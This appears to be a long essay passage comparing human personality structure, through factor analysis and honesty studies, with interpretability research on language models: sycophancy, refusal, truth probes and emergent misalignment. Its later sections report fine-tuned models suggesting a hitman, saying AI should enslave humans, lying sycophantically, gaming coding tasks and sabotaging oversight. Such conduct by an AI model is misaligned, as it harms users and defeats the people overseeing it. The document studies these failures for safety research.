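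*Personality Traits Below Facets* reports a similar analysis of two samples of German twins and also assesses whether nuances are heritable and stable over time. The follow-up study, *Personality characteristics below facets*, closely replicated its results with 6,287 people in six countries. Across the old and new data combined, the median agreement between raters on what was unique to an item was 0.12. This is low, but one item is a very short test. The evidence suggests that a person's habit of reading contracts is partly a trait in its own right, even if it also expresses conscientiousness.

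The top of the hierarchy is more controversial. Some psychologists, including DeYoung, group conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism under a broader factor called stability, and extraversion and openness under another called plasticity. Others put a single general factor above everything. But people who like to present themselves well will claim to be hard-working, kind and calm all at once, which would make ratings of these traits correlate even if the traits were unrelated. Biesanz and West (2004) found that the Big Five correlated when the ratings came from one person but not when they came from different people. DeYoung (2006) nevertheless found the two broader factors in data that combined several raters.

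Nearly all these levels come from questionnaires. Doris complains that psychologists came to rely on self-reports because observing behaviour is expensive, even though self-reports often correlate weakly or not at all with behaviour. A tidy hierarchy of self-descriptions is therefore limited evidence about how people's behaviour is organised.

### What a factor is

The broad traits come from factor analysis. Lewis Goldberg, for example, asked people to rate from 1 to 9 how accurately adjectives described them or other people. Ratings for "fearful" and "fretful" were strongly correlated, so the analysis grouped both under neuroticism.

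In the simplest version, one factor accounts for all the correlations. Let *x* be a person's score for a behaviour, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1. Then

*x* = λ*F* + *e*

*F* is the person's position on the factor, on the same kind of scale. The loading, λ, is how closely the behaviour follows the factor, and *e* is the remainder, the part of the behaviour that the factor does not explain. If the remainders of two behaviours are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between the behaviours is the product of their loadings.

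Suppose four honest behaviours have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They should then correlate as follows:

| | Returns excess change | Marks own test fairly | Admits mistakes | Keeps promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns excess change | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Marks own test fairly | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Admits mistakes | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Keeps promises | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

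In practice, researchers start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. The correlations among the first three behaviours give a squared loading for returning change of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The squared loading is the share of a behaviour's variance that the factor accounts for. The four shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, so the factor accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance overall.

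We can also use the table to check whether one factor is enough. If it is, then when we divide the four behaviours into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations, we should get the same product however we pair them. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis, used the differences between such products to test for a single factor. In 1934 Maller applied this test to correlations from Hartshorne and May's project and concluded that the tests of honesty, helpfulness, self-control and persistence shared a common factor. The project has therefore supplied evidence both for and against a general trait of good character.

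With two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, and researchers by convention choose the simplest, as the blogger tailcalled explains in *Beyond the lexical personality traits*. The choice is like deciding which way the axes run on a map. We can describe the same towns by how far north and east they are, or by how far north-east and south-east. A factor called "conscientiousness" therefore depends partly on where researchers chose to draw the axes.

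### General factors and narrower ones

Psychologists have two main ways of putting a general factor above narrower ones. In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects the narrower factors, and these affect behaviour. General honesty might make people honest about money, which in turn makes them return excess change. In a bifactor model, the general factor and a narrower one each affect the behaviour directly:

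*x* = λ*G* + μ*S* + *e*

*G* is the general factor, *S* is a narrower factor such as honesty about money, and λ and μ are the behaviour's loadings on *G* and *S*.

Six behaviours, three about money and three about feelings, might each have a loading of 0.5 on general honesty and 0.5 on the narrower factor for their own group. Two behaviours in the same group would then correlate at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and two in different groups at 0.25. The general factor would account for 25 per cent of each behaviour's variance and the narrower factor for another 25 per cent, while neither would account for the remaining half.

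The shares change if we add up the six scores. The general factor contributes (6 × 0.5)² = 9 units of variance to the total, the two narrower factors contribute 2 × (3 × 0.5)² = 4.5, and the remainders contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3. The general factor therefore accounts for 9 of 16.5 units, or about 55 per cent. So a claim about how much of honesty is general is ambiguous unless we know whether it concerns single acts or a total score.

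A hierarchical model produces the same correlations if every behaviour loads on its group's factor, and each group's factor loads on general honesty, at about 0.71. We could not tell from the data in this example whether general honesty affects behaviour directly or only through honesty about money and honesty about feelings.

Burton (1963) reanalysed the more reliable of Hartshorne and May's tests and found that the largest single dimension accounted for roughly 35 to 43 per cent of the variance. Modest correlations between tests are enough to produce a figure in this range. Six tests that all correlate at 0.25 would give 37.5 per cent, and six unrelated tests would still give 17 per cent, because each contributes a sixth of the total variance. Burton's result suggests that the children differed somewhat in general honesty, but that most of the variation was specific to particular tests.

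### Three explanations of the same correlations

Psychologists usually explain a factor by positing a common cause. On this account, people who return excess change also tend to admit mistakes because something in them, such as a strong dislike of deceiving others, affects both. Spearman similarly thought of general intelligence as a single capacity underlying people's performance on many mental tests.

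Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small causes could produce the same pattern. In an example with 1,000 independent influences of equal strength, such as particular lessons, fears and memories, returning change might depend on a random 640 and marking a test fairly on a random 490. The two behaviours would share, on average, about 640 × 490 / 1,000 = 314 influences. Their correlation would be the number they share divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or 314 / 560 = 0.56.

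This matches the correlation in the table above, and the other five correlations match too if admitting mistakes depends on 360 of the influences and keeping promises on 250. A factor analysis would find a single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, although no single cause corresponds to it. The closest match to that factor is the sum of all 1,000 influences.

Honest behaviours might also reinforce one another. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed that cognitive abilities do this, in a theory of intelligence they call mutualism. A good memory helps a child to learn words, for example, and a large vocabulary makes things easier to remember. Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues (2012) argued that personality traits are networks of tendencies that reinforce one another in this way. In their example, people who like parties meet more people, and people who like people go to more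 parties, so the two tendencies can occur together without a hidden quantity of extraversion causing both.

A simple version has two behaviours, *x* and *y*. Each has its own independent source, *a* or *b*, with equal variance, and gets a boost of 0.3 times the level of the other:

*x* = *a* + 0.3*y*

*y* = *b* + 0.3*x*

Although *a* and *b* are unrelated, *x* and *y* correlate at 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55. A model of this kind can exactly reproduce every correlation in the table of honest behaviours if the strength of influence between each pair is set suitably.

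All three explanations fit the same table and the same loadings, so collecting data from more people of the same sort would not help tell them apart. A factor model's better fit is not evidence for a common cause if overlapping influences or mutual reinforcement would fit the data equally well.

The three accounts make different predictions about interventions. If a common cause is responsible, strengthening it should improve all four honest behaviours in proportion to their loadings, but rewarding a child only for returning change need not affect the others. In the model of mutual reinforcement, raising *a* by 1 raises *x* by about 1.1 and *y* by about 0.33, so rewarding one behaviour also strengthens the other. On Thomson's account, the result depends on which of the small influences someone changes. Removing 50 that affect only two behaviours would weaken only those two.

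The explanations also differ on whether a trait is unified. Honesty would be a unified trait if all its tracks depended on a common cause within each person. It would be a clustered trait if its tracks reinforced one another, which is one of the processes that hold Boyd's property clusters together. Thomson's account is harder to classify, because any two behaviours share part of their basis but there may be no part that all of them share.

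### Differences between people and structure within one person

Even when differences between people have a common cause, that cause need not be a mechanism inside each person. Strict parents, for example, may make their children more honest about both money and mistakes, but each child may still have learned the two habits as separate rules.

Correlations between people also don't show how one person's behaviour changes over time. Practised typists tend to be faster and make fewer errors than beginners, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across people. But when any one typist types faster than usual, they tend to make more errors. If a beginner averages 30 words a minute with 8 errors a page, and an expert averages 80 words a minute with 2 errors a page, the beginner shouldn't expect to make fewer errors by typing faster.

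We can divide any score into a person's average and that day's departure from it. Correlations between people mainly reflect the averages, while correlations within a person reflect the departures. The two are guaranteed to match only under strict conditions, chiefly that everyone's behaviour follows the same process and that this process does not change over time. Peter Molenaar used simulations to show that researchers can fit a simple factor model to a group even when its members have quite different structures.

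To study structure within people, researchers have to measure each person many times. Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998) asked 22 people to rate their own behaviour and feelings every day for 90 days. The correlations averaged over all 22 people resembled the Big Five, but individuals often departed from this pattern, and the five factors described some of them poorly.

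## Traits that come apart inside a model

Psychologists have to infer the structure of a person's character from what the person says and does. Researchers can also record a language model's activations as it responds, change them, and see which behaviours change. They have done this most thoroughly for sycophancy, and have studied parts of caution and honesty in similar ways.

### Agreement, flattery and simple sums

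Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's false claim even though it could give the right answer, and genuine agreement when it repeats a true claim. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

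The researchers built one set of questions from simple sums and eight from factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model reliably got right when the prompt included no user opinion. The correct answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the next best, and to appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts. They varied the praise independently of whether the claim was true, so that neither predicted the other. The prompts also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user "brilliant" for a simple subtraction would be absurd.

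They computed each behaviour's direction as a difference between average activations at the end of each response. They did this at every layer for all nine sets of questions, then extracted the main direction the nine results shared. They compared the behaviours by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model studied, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly converged again. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, showed the same early overlap and later split.

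Next they steered the model, adding the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise and subtracting the one for genuine agreement. These are the average changes across layers in Qwen3-30B, in percentage points:

| Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

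Steering was also selective in two smaller models, though less so in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9 points.

### What the steering could and could not detect

The table is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. Before steering, the model almost never agreed with false claims, so sycophantic agreement had plenty of room to rise, but it hardly changed when the researchers increased praise. However, they measured praise narrowly, by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, which would miss subtler flattery.

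The table is less informative about the two kinds of agreement. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim, so steering towards sycophantic agreement could not have raised genuine agreement. Sycophantic agreement was already near zero, so suppressing genuine agreement could not have lowered it much. A single mechanism for agreeing with users might therefore have produced similar numbers.

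A harder test, with more room for change, used questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Without steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its answers. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of agreement are partly separable.

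Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested longer conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while adding the direction for genuine agreement made it give in only 0.02 of a turn earlier. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

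### Early overlap and later separation

The early layers seem to encode whether the response matches the user's claim, which it does in both genuine and sycophantic agreement. Later layers also encode whether the claim is true. When the researchers deleted the directions for genuine agreement from the early layers, sycophantic agreement became harder to detect there. Deleting them from later layers made little difference.

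The two behaviours probably share part of their basis in the model's earlier layers and have separate parts in later layers. If the shared early signal helps to cause both behaviours, damaging it should weaken both. The steering experiments don't show whether it does, because steering began to have an effect only around layer 20, after the directions had started to diverge.

The low cosine in the later layers does not rule out a shared component either, because perpendicular directions can share one. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but have the same first number. If that number stands for agreement and the second for the falsity of the claim, these could be the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, with the same amount of agreement in each.

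Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only that sycophancy cannot be a single mechanism throughout, so its forms could still share structure that their method would miss. They also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction computed from a mixture of flattery and false agreement overlaps with the directions for both, so adding it increases both. Being able to steer a behavior with a single direction is therefore weak evidence that it is a single trait.

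### One definition and several mechanisms

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a unified definition. They describe sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment, which includes being polite and supportive, and epistemic integrity, which includes respecting evidence and correcting mistakes. A response is sycophantic if it meets three conditions:

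1. The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The response shifts towards it.
3. The shift makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for example by leaving out a needed correction.

This definition covers some cases that a test of agreement would miss. If someone wants to quit their job because of their horoscope and asks how to word a resignation letter, a model could write an excellent letter without endorsing astrology and still meet all three conditions. The definition also excludes some flattery. If a model calls the professor brilliant and correctly answers 6, Vennemeyer and colleagues count this as sycophantic praise, while Li and colleagues count it as sycophantic only if the praise could mislead.

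Behaviours that fit one definition can still have separate mechanisms, as with Ryle's "hook". Li and colleagues list four "mechanisms", such as accepting a false premise or changing position under pressure, but these are ways a response can shift, not causes inside the model. Their evidence so far is a pilot in which annotators applied the definition to 48 items, which is evidence about whether people can use the definition, not about how models work.

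Their account does suggest that false agreement and flattery have a common origin, since they think training may reward user satisfaction at the expense of correction. If so, sycophancy could be a clustered trait, because changing what graders reward would tend to affect both.

### Recognising harm and refusing

The most relevant experiments for the cautious model concern refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for one direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and another that distinguishes refused requests from accepted ones. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the informative cases were the mistakes. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmless requests. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two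 directions was only about 0.1.

Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger signal of harm should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". When the request was harmless, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

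The researchers also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and the models' internal signal of harm hardly changed. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse without losing its ability to recognise harm.

Later papers support the distinction but show that it varies. *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the two directions changes with depth, and that in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in the late layers. It proposes training that ties them more closely together. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model's middle layers detect harm in much the same way across languages, although the model refuses less reliably in some of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. Refusal seemed to depend on harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.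 Two models may therefore refuse in similar ways based on different information.

Refusals given for different reasons seem to have something in common. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares declining because a request is dangerous with declining because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, which is close to hedging. The two share a dominant direction, but each also has a distinct component. What the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that 11 kinds of refusal have different directions, but that steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often.

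Refusals seem to start from different reasons and converge, unlike the two kinds of agreement, which start together and then separate. In this way, refusals resemble the "alarm" in the imaginary model, which responded both to explosives and to file deletion. Training might therefore change how a model responds to one reason without changing how it responds to the others. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm directions vary more between categories of risk than the refusal directions do, which is some evidence against a single estimate of harm producing all of a model's caution. None of these experiments tested whether the harm signal also affects questions about files or referrals to doctors.

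*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a set of weights involved in writing harmful content made a model produce much less of it. The model could still largely recognise harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. The paper also reports a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing. Recognising harm, refusing and producing harm therefore have at least partly separate bases, although the mechanism for producing harm seems to be shared across types of harm.

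### Does one direction cover every lie?

If a model's honesty had a single basis, a detector trained on one kind of falsehood might also work on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with linear probes. A probe is a direction chosen so that an activation's position along it best separates true statements from false ones. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds. They measured success as the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

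In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instructions. A probe trained on these reversed cases scored about 0.28 on the ordinary ones, so it tended to rank true and false the wrong way round.

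The model may still have a general representation of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it performed well on every one. A probe trained on a single kind may fail on others because it mixes the general signal with features peculiar to that kind. The researchers then removed the general directions and found others that worked for only one kind of truth. They conclude that the model contains directions of every degree of generality. However, the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

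They also found that plain cosines can be misleading. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 of them, and a plain cosine counts all the dimensions equally. Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two vary independently, weighting each dimension by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. This reflects the similar readings the probes give on real activations. Weighted cosines accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for plain ones. The low plain cosines for sycophancy and refusal are therefore less conclusive than the steering results.

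Post-training seems to have increased the separation between sycophantic lying and other falsehood. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained assistant versions.

Not all of the directions that detected falsehood made answers more accurate. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were too small to change answers reliably. The general direction also partly reflected sycophancy, which might explain the reduction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that the directions useful for detecting deception can differ from those useful for controlling it.

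Evidence is mixed on whether a single probe can detect deception in general. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe improved detection by 0.032 on a scale where perfect performance is 1. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that the main dimension of variation in a model's activations, recorded while it played different characters, separated harmful characters from harmless ones. Probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when they used only a few such dimensions. Different lies may therefore share something at the level of the character a model portrays, even if they differ in detail.

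### Adding traits together

If two traits had entirely separate bases, researchers should be able to add both to a model without either affecting the other. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, worked out what should happen when the directions overlap. They assume that a small step changes each trait in proportion to how far it goes along that trait's direction. Let α be the cosine between two directions of length 1. Adding 1 unit of the first and λ units of the second gives

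change in first trait = 1 + λα

change in second trait = α + λ

If α is 0.6, λ = 0.4 raises the second trait by 1 and the first by 1.24. If α is −0.6, raising the second trait by 1 takes λ = 1.6, and the first rises by only 0.04. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no value of λ gives both traits in full in this case. Adding 2.5 units of each direction would, by this arithmetic, raise each trait by 1, but it would move the activations more than twice as far, where the assumption of proportional effects is less reliable.

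Their own experiments were about measuring traits consistently, so the evidence on combining traits comes from other papers. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" correlate at 0.60, but steering towards "nervous" changed carelessness only 18 per cent as much as it changed nervousness. Overlap between directions seems to predict whether a side effect is positive or negative, but it predicts the size poorly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a test of all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one model at maximum steering strength. The traits combined constructively in 64 pairs, one dominated the other in 67, and they interfered destructively in 40. Destructive interference never occurred when the model was naturally inclined towards one of the traits.

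Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, combined traits by editing a model's weights. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's fine-tuned weights gave ten "personality vectors", which they could add to the original model in any amount. When they added one vector at a time, the amount correlated above 0.9 with the model's score for that trait. When they added five at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly dropped half of each vector's changes and scaled up the rest, as one would expect if the vectors had been interfering with one another.

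The ten vectors overlapped considerably, with cosines above 0.3, and this affected the model's behaviour when a vector was subtracted. Subtracting the vector for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting the vector for low extraversion should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, to 2.75. Subtracting the "low" vector lowered the score for all five traits, although Sun and colleagues describe these scores as having increased.

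A shared component would explain this. Suppose the "high" vector is *c* + *t* and the "low" vector is *c* − *t*, where *t* is specific to extraversion and *c* is common to both. If their effects on the score simply add up, then

−*c* − *t* = 1.35 − 2.80 = −1.45

−*c* + *t* = 2.75 − 2.80 = −0.05

This gives *c* = 0.75 and *t* = 0.70, so the common part affects the score about as much as the specific part. The same calculation for adding the vectors gives about 0.4 for the common part, so the effects are only roughly additive. After subtraction, the models tended to say that, as an AI, they had no feelings, so the common part may be largely a tendency to talk like a person with feelings.

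This is the closest evidence here about whether personality traits share weights, but it concerns the changes that training made, not the basis of traits the model already had. All ten models were also trained on the same type of dialogue, which could make their changes overlap even if the traits had nothing in common. One could fine-tune an eleventh model on neutral dialogues of this type and remove its changes from the other ten vectors to see how much of the overlap remains.

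## Narrow training that changes broad character

Sun and colleagues set out to change their models' personalities. Other researchers have changed a model's behaviour on many subjects by training it on something much narrower, such as computer code. If training on one track changes behaviour on many others, something must connect the tracks, either inside the model or in the training data.

### Insecure code and eight unrelated questions

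Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment on the flaw. For example, when a user wanted a function that copies a file, the code copied the file and also gave everyone permission to alter it.

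After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. The researchers then gave it eight open-ended prompts unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what to do about a husband the user had had enough of. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 on both agreement with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

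By this standard, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. One answer suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband, and another said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent in the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero in the smaller GPT-4o mini.

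The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 per cent on a longer list of 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment increased, and it appeared in some models that had shown none before. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that a model with "evil" instructions had produced, which often included numbers such as 666. Misalignment was again strongest when the test questions resembled the training data. So the new disposition is broad, but it is easier to trigger in some circumstances than in others.

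Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help, so the training did not damage all of their good conduct. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to accept such requests and did not find the same broad misalignment in them. This double dissociation suggests that volunteering harm and agreeing to requests for it have at least partly separate bases.

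### The same code, written on request

In another control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not produce it.

This control matters because the model learned to produce the same responses in both cases. If writing insecure code and recommending crimes went together only because one mechanism produced both, training on the code should have strengthened that mechanism whatever the user had asked for. The result suggests instead that the connection depends on what the response expresses in its context. The same conduct can express different characters, as it does with Ryle's two hotel-keepers. Putting a flaw into code for someone who asked for working software is a kind of betrayal, while giving a teacher an example of a flaw is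 ordinary help.

Betley and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the code rather than from its content. A more mundane possible explanation is that the model is already quite willing to write insecure code for someone who asks, so examples that request it for teaching would give the model less to learn and change its weights less.

Nadaf's experiments compare training steps of equal size, which helps separate the direction of learning from the amount. For each dataset, Nadaf calculated the first step that the Adam optimiser would take, and how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned ones. Insecure code that nobody had requested raised it more than the same code provided for teaching in 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions, so intent seems to affect the direction of learning as well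 as the amount. But most of the first step's effect had nothing to do with bad intent. The difference between the two datasets was only about 7 per cent of the effect they shared, and a step towards ordinary, harmless conversation had a larger effect than insecure code did.

Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not show the contrast in their behaviour either. They were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The control is strong evidence about the models Betley and colleagues tested, but it may not hold for smaller ones.

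### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes inside GPT-4o. It first shows that the effect extends beyond code. Training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, each with its own activation direction. From a set of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of the 10 made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They called the most effective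 one the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whatever subject the training had covered.

That one feature controls so much misbehaviour suggests a unified trait but does not establish one, because the sycophancy experiments showed that a single direction can move several separate behaviours if it overlaps with the directions for each. Some of the misbehaviours can also appear without the others. Wang and colleagues describe models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks and became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage human oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

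*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Clemens Vetter, not the philosopher of dispositions, with Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open models. One copy of each model was trained on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come only from training on the subject. The copies trained on bad advice had misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent, while those trained on good advice showed almost no misalignment.

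Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with good or bad conduct. Among those that did, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions became more active in all four models. Features for refusing, empathy and being an assistant became less active. Since the changes include sarcasm and role-play, they fit a change of character better than an increase in a single quality such as malice.

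Steering supports this interpretation. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature raised misalignment to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In the smaller Gemma 2 9B, however, the three strongest features produced different kinds of misconduct in response to the same prompt. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to lectures on how men and women should behave, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. The features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it, and in two of the models the top features failed to remove it across all three subjects. If all the misconduct depended on one feature, suppressing that feature should have worked every time.

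These results share a weakness, which is that the researchers chose their final features partly because the features affected misalignment or had descriptions that sounded relevant. Vetter and colleagues found that randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so the effect is not a side effect of steering in general. But both groups found the features by looking at models that were already misaligned.

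### A persona subspace found before the bad training

Nadaf avoided this by looking for the relevant directions before any bad training. The original Qwen model wrote answers under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

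Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each, which define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Subspaces defined by four random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional space would score about 0.0008 (4/5,120). The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the subject is code or sport. About 82 per cent of the shared part lay outside the corresponding subspace for writing style, so style alone does not explain the overlap.

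Next came three interventions, each with its own control:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout the bad training | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added | No misalignment with a random direction |
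| Stop the weights from changing along the subspace during the bad training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |

The first two results are good evidence that this subspace has a causal role in the model's misalignment. For the cautious model, Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting caution with recklessness, then used it to control a much wider range of misconduct. In this model at least, caution seems to share something with the rest of good character. However, the word "dangerously" in the instructions may have suggested malice as well as carelessness, so the subspace may not be specific to caution.

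An important limitation of the first result is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice. Its score for this fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless medical advice may be part of the reckless character, in which case we would expect both to disappear together. But removing the subspace may also have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these possibilities.

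The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after the bad training, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. Either the trained model could misbehave in ways that did not depend on the subspace, or removing it at that stage was a weaker intervention.

### What the third intervention shows about the weights

The restriction on the weights had no effect, even though the misalignment must have its basis in them. This result shows that training can increase activity along a direction without changing any weight along that direction.

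A small example shows how. Suppose the strength of a persona signal is

*p* = 4*u*

where *u* is the output of an earlier layer and 4 is a weight. At first *u* is 0.1, so *p* is 0.4. Nadaf's restriction is like forbidding training to change the 4. But training can still change the earlier weights that determine *u*. If *u* rises to 1, *p* rises to 4, and everything that depends on *p* changes with it. Setting *p* itself to zero would prevent all these changes, however training had altered *u*.

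On this account, the misalignment arises because weights that existed before the bad training turn the persona signal into many kinds of behaviour, and weights that changed during the training strengthen that signal. A researcher who looked only for changes along the persona directions would miss nearly all of these weight changes. In misaligned models that other researchers had published, changes along those directions made up about 0.3 per cent of the total change in the weights. Nadaf also tried to remove the subspace from the weights after training, but the same amount of steering as before still brought the misconduct back.

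Changes along the subspace can contribute to misalignment even though they are not necessary for it. When Nadaf allowed the weights to change only along the subspace, 11.5 per cent of answers were misaligned, although the model also learned the bad advice much less well. The results for activations and weights are also not fully comparable, because seven kinds of weight were trained in the experiments on activations and only two in the experiments on weights.

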